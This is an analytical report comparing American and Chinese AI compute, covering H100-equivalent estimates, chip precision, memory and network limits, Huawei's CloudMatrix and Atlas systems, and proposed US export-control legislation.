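If SemiAnalysis meant only the power of the chips themselves, both results would be higher. Even the lower result is more than twice Zakaria's 452,000 and above Epoch AI's median of 660,000. However, some of these chips may have arrived in 2026, after the period that Zakaria's and Epoch AI's estimates cover. Adding 1.0 million H100e to the official total for September gives 3.6 million, the same as IFP's implied figure for China. Smuggled chips could explain the difference between those two totals if Chinese officials left them out entirely, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

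### Ratios between the United States and China

Writers on AI policy quote a US-to-China ratio more often than a total. Published ratios range from about 2 to 1 to more than 100 to 1, mostly because they compare different things.

The gap between the United States and China is smallest in counts that include every kind of computing. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering said in September that China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%, according to Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*. That is a ratio of 2.2 to 1. The ratio is nearly the same for electrical capacity, as Everlyn and colleagues count 56 gigawatts of data centres in the United States at the end of 2026 and over 24 in China. Neither ratio measures AI compute, and most of the Chinese data-centre capacity does not run AI chips. Zakaria's 1.82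 million H100e in China would use about 2.7 gigawatts at the power draw of H100s, though real Chinese AI chips need more power for the same work. Estimates of China's data-centre capacity are also unreliable, with published figures that differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

Recent estimates of AI compute are closer together. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States a 9 to 1 advantage. *America and China*, Dan Wang's article for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, published two weeks later, puts it at roughly 7 to 1. ServerNews reports a ratio of about 16 to 1 from IFP, but that is for compute used to train models.

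Much of the variation can come from scope alone. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or at least 14 million H100e. The cloud company CoreWeave had another 852,000 and Elon Musk's xAI about 550,000. Dividing their combined 15.4 million by different Chinese totals gives:

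| Way of counting | American companies, H100e | China, H100e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership, Epoch AI | 15.4 million | 1.1 million | 14 to 1 |
| Chips in China, ChinaTalk | 15.4 million | 1.82 million | 8 to 1 |
| Compute available to users, ChinaTalk | 14.4 million | 2.85 million | 5 to 1 |

The last row moves Zakaria's 1 million rented H100e from the American side to the Chinese side. Chinese companies also rent from Japanese and Southeast Asian providers, so the American total should fall by less than that, but this hardly changes the ratio. All three rows omit smaller American owners, such as Tesla and most of the specialised cloud companies, and would be somewhat higher if they were included.

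The effect of John Moolenaar's proposal to cap China's compute at 10% of American capacity would also depend on how the rule defined China's compute. On these figures, China had 7% of the American total by legal ownership, 12% by location and 20% by use, so it would have been below the cap by the first measure and at twice the cap by the third.

The ratios for new chips are even larger. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that the Hudson Institute quotes puts American production at 6.89 million B300e, between 43 and 111 times Huawei's. In an earlier analysis, IFP calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all exports and nobody smuggled any chips, but neither condition held. These ratios compare the compute each side adds in a year, which changes the ratio between their existing stocks only gradually.

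China's share of the world's AI compute can therefore fall even as China adds a great deal. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips and Huawei's output would bring the world total to about 44 million, not counting new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. IFP's figure of 4.6 million for China would be at most 10.5% of the world total, down from 14% a year earlier by ChinaTalk's figures.

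## What can China do with this much compute?

Later in April 2026, ChinaTalk used its estimate in a dispute with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that China already had enough compute to build the most advanced AI. ChinaTalk replied that two countries with the same total compute can differ greatly in what they can build.

Huang argues that a large number of weak chips can replace a smaller number of strong ones because developers can divide AI work among chips running in parallel. Weak chips use more electricity for the same work, but China has abundant power and, Huang says, empty data centres already connected to it. He considers Chinese 7-nanometre chips essentially equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which he says developers trained most of today's models. He says Huawei can connect such chips because it is "a networking company". He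 also expects larger gains from better algorithms, which he says could still improve performance tenfold, than from hardware, which he estimates improves by about 25% a year.

China doesn't need to match the United States to do any of this. Huang put US compute at 100 times that of anywhere else, but he thinks a country needs only a certain amount to build a model capable of serious cyberattacks, and that China has passed that threshold. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that any extra compute helps, because a country with more of it reaches a capability sooner and can run more copies of the finished model. He argued that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Both can be right, since a developer may need a minimum amount of compute to train such a model, and a country's total compute still affects how soon and how widely it can use one.

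Some of Huang's evidence is weak, and Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington accepted his argument. He said that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, but ChinaTalk points out that these are mostly older designs for cars and washing machines. It calculates that one B200 does about 20,000 times as much arithmetic as a typical car microcontroller. Zakaria's conversion factor implies a B200 half that fast, but a ratio of 10,000 would support the same conclusion. Huang also said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of AI chips in its record year, but SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 for 2025.

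### Precision, memory and networks

ChinaTalk's best argument concerns three properties that an H100e total leaves out, one of which is numerical precision. The total compares chips at 8 bits per number (ChinaTalk's article mistakenly calls these "digits"). Eight bits can represent 256 different values and four bits only 16, so 4-bit calculations are much coarser, but a chip designed for them runs them about twice as fast as 8-bit ones. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate at 4 bits, unlike its older Hopper chips. For work that tolerates 4 bits, a B200 is therefore equivalent to about five H100s instead of 2.5.

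ChinaTalk says developers already train newer models at 4 bits. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the House Select Committee on China, notes that some research has found a loss of quality at extremely low precision. Either way, the chips inside China would gain little from 4-bit training. Zakaria's smuggling estimate implies about 65,000 Blackwells, which support 4-bit training, in 2025. They would supply 9% of the country's 1.82 million H100e. The Ascend 910C lacks even the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses for its comparisons. A developer who trains in that format on H100s would have to use 16 bits on a 910C, which would then count as 0.38 of an H100 instead of 0.77.

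Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip's memory delivers data to its processor, matters most when a model writes its answer. For each token the model reads billions of stored values and does only a few calculations with each. Suppose that a chip holds 40 gigabytes of a model and must read all of it at every step. Dividing its bandwidth by 40 gigabytes gives the maximum number of steps per second:

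| Chip | H100e | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Steps per second | Bandwidth per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 | 80 | 4.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 120 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 200 | 3.2 |

A B200 can answer a user two and a half times as fast as a 910C because its memory bandwidth is higher. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, has a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second. ChinaTalk concludes that much of the arithmetic capacity in a fleet of weak chips would go unused while the processors waited for data, but its own figures do not support this for the 910C. A fleet of 910Cs would have 30% more total memory bandwidth than a fleet of B200s with the same compute in H100e. However, each 910C is slower, so a developer has to spread a model over more chips and rely more on the network.

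An H100e count can also greatly understate how useful a chip is. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e because its arithmetic is slow, but its memory is fast. If an H20 matches an H100 at generating answers, China's 1.5 million H20s can do as much of that work as 1.5 million H100s, though ChinaTalk counts them as 224,000. They are still poor chips for training, where arithmetic speed matters more.

ChinaTalk rates the 910C slightly below the H20 even for training, but cites no measurement to support this. By Zakaria's factors, a 910C does five times as much arithmetic as an H20, so the rating could be right only if Huawei's software and other hardware wasted most of that arithmetic.

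The network between chips is slower than the memory inside them. Eight linked B200s can read their own memory at a combined 64 terabytes a second but exchange data at only 14.4. During training, the chips have to combine their results after every step. Suppose that a step takes 0.9 seconds of arithmetic and 0.1 seconds of communication. A developer then switches to three times as many chips, each with a third of the speed and a third of the network bandwidth. The arithmetic still takes 0.9 seconds, but if each chip has as much data to send as before, communication takes 0.3 seconds. Adding more of the weak chips shortens only the arithmetic:

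| Number of weak chips | Arithmetic, seconds | Communication, seconds | Whole step, seconds | Speed compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.0 |
| 4 times as many | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| 10 times as many | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 3.1 |

The times are invented, and real developers do some of the communication while the arithmetic is still running. But the example shows why using "4x, 10x" as many chips, as Huang suggested, would not make training 4 or 10 times faster. ChinaTalk adds that slow links can make training fail because updates arrive late. That is mainly a risk when chips continue without waiting for each other. If they wait, slow links delay training but do not make it fail.

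These three properties, together with better software, presumably explain why a B300 generated about 15 times as much text as an H100 in SemiAnalysis's comparison, even though it can do only about 2.4 times as much arithmetic.

### Two countries with 2 million H100e each

ChinaTalk illustrates its argument with two imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis:

| Type of chip | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
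|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips, such as Blackwells | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Capable chips, such as H100s in Nvidiana and Ascend 910Bs in Huaweiopolis | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Older or weaker chips, such as H20s | 650,000 | 6,500,000 |
| All chips | 1,550,000 | 7,000,000 |

Nvidiana keeps its frontier chips in a few data centres with fast links, so tens of thousands of them can work on one model. Huaweiopolis has spread its 50,000 frontier chips across several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of frontier models, but that Huaweiopolis cannot, no matter how many weak chips it adds.

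In this example, Huaweiopolis has weaker chips and has also not put its best ones together. A government or a large company could fix the second problem without acquiring new chips. The totals are also approximate. At Zakaria's conversion factors, neither country quite reaches 2 million H100e unless some of its chips are better than the examples ChinaTalk names.

By Zakaria's count, China's compute resembles Huaweiopolis's at home and Nvidiana's abroad. China has about 4.8 million chips on its own territory, including smuggled ones, averaging 0.38 H100e each, compared with 0.29 for Huaweiopolis and 1.29 for Nvidiana in ChinaTalk's example. Chinese companies also rent 1.03 million H100e in other countries. If all of that were B200s, it would be about 410,000 frontier chips, more than Nvidiana has. Some of the rented chips are in large clusters built for a single customer, such as the one in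 Johor. China's ability to train frontier models may therefore depend more on the rented third of its compute than on the rest.

### CloudMatrix 384 and the Atlas 950

Huawei is trying to overcome the network problem with systems that make many chips work like one large computer. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs. A reader replying to ChinaTalk's article gave the system's reported specifications and argued that the competition had moved from single chips to whole systems. The closest Nvidia product is the NVL72, which links 72 Blackwells. The NVL72 figures below are 72 times those of a B200.

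| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Computing power, H100e | 300 | 180 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1,229 | 576 |

Huawei's system does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic and has twice the memory bandwidth, but it needs more than five times as many chips. It also uses much more electricity, and Chan confirms that Huawei's systems are less power-efficient than comparable American ones. Huang's point about cheap energy applies here because China can afford the power more easily than it can obtain the chips.

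Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that White House officials considered CloudMatrix 384 as good as the NVL72, and that this contributed to the decision to allow H200 sales. Representative John Moolenaar objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025). He wrote that matching one server with five times as many chips proved little, because a country's total compute was decisive. ChinaTalk disagrees with Huang for nearly the opposite reason, arguing that total compute matters less than the quality and concentration of the best chips.

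Huawei's next system, the much larger Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links 8,192 Ascend 950 chips and performs 8 exaflops at 8 bits, equal to about 4,000 H100e. Unlike the 910C, the new chips can also calculate at 4 bits, which doubles their speed. According to the same reader, the links between them carry 16 petabytes a second, or about 2 terabytes a second per chip. ChinaTalk's B200 example has slightly less, 1.8 terabytes a second per chip, and connects only eight chips. On paper, these figures seem to support Huang's remark about Huawei's networking skill. At the same efficiency as the original run, one such system could repeat the reported training of DeepSeek-V3 in about a month.

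These are specifications, not measurements of real training runs. Chinese practitioners gave more modest accounts of Huawei's chips at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), they described the chips as about two generations behind the leaders, and one called them "less than H100". The Hudson Institute gives a similar assessment of the Ascend 950PR. It estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

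Developers can train large models on Ascend chips. Zhipu trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on them, according to Graylin and colleagues, a year after DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run. But most frontier training in China still relied on Blackwell-class chips abroad. Triolo expects companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba to move inference and smaller training jobs to Huawei chips first. They would move their main training runs only once Huawei's Atlas 950 system proved reliable or they could no longer depend on Nvidia chips. Huawei did not plan to have the full system ready until the last quarter of 2026.

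The Ascends are better suited to serving models, since a provider can run many separate copies without linking thousands of chips. Triolo thinks the Atlas 950 will suit high-volume inference. Graylin, who attended the same conference, thinks Huawei's approach is much less effective at lowering the cost per token than at speeding up training. Both could be right if Huawei can supply plenty of capacity but at a high price.

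### How Chinese developers share the compute

No single developer controls all of China's compute. ChinaTalk argues that for China to compete through sheer numbers, its companies would have to pool their chips more than any American laboratory has, which is unlikely while they compete so fiercely. Dividing all 2.85 million H100e equally among the fifteen companies and laboratories in Corvino's training budget would give each 190,000, about a ninth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

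In practice, the compute is divided unevenly and less of it goes to training, which accounts for under a quarter of Corvino's minimum estimate of installed chips. ByteDance is better placed than most of its competitors because of its large cluster in Johor.

The shortages that Chinese developers reported in early 2026 continued into July, when developers told Graylin that they still wanted more high-end chips. However, he describes the scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Engineers also have to spend time adapting models to Chinese chips. Several people he met argued that a shortage of compute leaves laboratories with less for safety testing. They have a motive to say this, because they want the United States to relax its controls, but the trade-off is plausible.

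Chipmakers face shortages too. According to Moolenaar's December letter, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported a month earlier that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's production capacity to give Huawei priority. That report is hard to reconcile with Huang's statement that China has "too much capacity", unless he meant the older chips.

Besides facing export controls, Chinese companies have much less money to spend than American ones, as Chan points out. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Graylin reports that Chinese developers earn little at home from chatbots and other text services, and that foreign customers account for a growing share of their revenue. Even if the United States lifted every restriction, many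 Chinese developers could not afford to buy chips on the American scale.

### Why the models are only months behind

In April 2026 Chan put the lag between the best Chinese and American models at "several months or more". In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems on benchmarks. Comparing released models may understate the gap, because American developers do not always release a model as soon as it is ready. As Patel mentioned to Huang, Anthropic at first held back its Mythos model and gave selected American companies access so they could fix weaknesses in their software.

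A lag of months is short compared with the difference in compute. American companies owned about eight times as many H100e at the end of 2025 as there were in China. Since sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, this lead can be converted into time:

ln 8 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 2.3 years

With rented chips included, the ratio is about five to one and the estimated lag is 1.8 years. If the quality of a country's best model depended only on its total compute, Chinese models would be about two years behind.

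Part of the explanation is that no developer trains a model on a whole country's chips. A country's best model depends on the compute available to its best-equipped laboratory, and the United States, like China, divides its larger total among many companies and uses. The rented Blackwells also help, because they are the chips best suited to training.

Another part is efficiency. Chinese developers rely heavily on the design of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which uses only some parts of the model for each token. DeepSeek also developed a way for its models to consider only the most relevant parts of a long text, which Zhipu adopted. Moonshot trained its Kimi-K2-Thinking model to store numbers at 4 bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Chan says these methods matter more to Chinese laboratories because they have less compute. But American developers can use the same methods, many of which Chinese companies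 publish, so efficiency narrows the gap only where Chinese companies are ahead in applying them.

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns through networks of accounts that hide who is behind them. Chan considers the practice serious but thinks it can improve a model only to a limited extent. He points to published Chinese research that American researchers recognise as original. Nobody has measured how much of the progress comes from each source.

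These explanations weaken the link between ChinaTalk's total and the quality of China's best model. They have much less effect on the link between the total and how many people and businesses China can serve. A developer can use a rival model's answers to build a better model of its own, but it still needs chips to run its model for every customer.

### The 10% cap and the SCALE Act

American lawmakers have proposed rules based on both China's total compute and the quality of individual chips. Moolenaar proposed his cap on the total in a letter to Lutnick dated 25 August 2025 (House Select Committee on China, 2025). ChinaTalk dates the proposal to December, but his December letter concerned the H200 and contained no cap. Under the August proposal, American companies could sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best it makes on a commercial scale, and China's total compute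 could not exceed 10% of America's. The cap on the total was meant to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", in which China accumulates compute by buying many chips that the first limit allows.

Moolenaar defined China's total as its own production plus chips sold into China. By Zakaria's count, the two add up to 1.37 million H100e, or about 9% of the 15.4 million that the largest American owners had at the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips, the category with poor evidence, raises the share to 12%. China would therefore be just below the cap or just above it, depending on whether regulators counted them.

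ChinaTalk presents Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, as a move away from limiting the total. In fact the bill keeps such a limit and makes it stricter. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), which Moolenaar introduced on 15 April, contains these two tests:

- An exported chip may have at most 110% of the performance of the best chip that China makes in volume. That chip must be both designed and manufactured in China, and its output must be enough to meet at least 25% of annual demand.
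- Officials should presume against a licence if the export would raise the total held by China and other listed countries above 5% of the AI hardware in the United States. This total includes chips that their companies use remotely.

Applying the 110% test requires estimates of each chip's performance, how many China makes and how many Chinese companies want. Huawei's highest-volume chip, the Ascend 950PR, might not meet the 25% of Chinese demand needed to qualify. Reported plans for 2026 include 750,000 of them, while IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of the year. At that pace, the 950PR would meet 19% of annual demand, and counting unfilled orders would lower that share. If no Chinese chip reaches 25%, the bill requires officials to deny all licences, so the 110% limit would not yet apply.

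Applying the 5% test requires an estimate of China's total compute, like ChinaTalk's. The bill would require the government to report separately on Chinese-made chips, imported chips and remote access, much as Zakaria does. A rough total would be enough for the test, though. Even the bottom of Zakaria's range, 1.8 million H100e, is about 12% of the American total. For his central figure of 2.85 million to fall below 5%, the United States would need more than 57 million H100e, while the whole world would have only 44 million by the end of 2026 if Nvidia and Huawei produce as much as expected. Officials would therefore start from a presumption of denial whichever estimate they used.

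The bill also limits memory and network bandwidth, not only arithmetic performance. H20s, which contribute little to ChinaTalk's total, would count for much more under a memory test. In this respect, the bill is closer to ChinaTalk's argument about quality than a cap measured in H100e would be.

One stated aim of the bill is to crowd Chinese chipmakers out of their own market with American hardware. A reader of ChinaTalk's article thought Beijing would never accept this, because Chinese companies would invest in catching up and then face imports of slightly better chips. The Chinese government has refused to let in most of the licensed H200s, which supports that view.

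The SCALE Act has made little progress. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no co-sponsors and no action since its introduction (*Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*). Congress has given priority to other bills. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

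Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, names three bills in that group, but not the SCALE Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. As Faisal describes them, none would require officials to estimate China's total compute.
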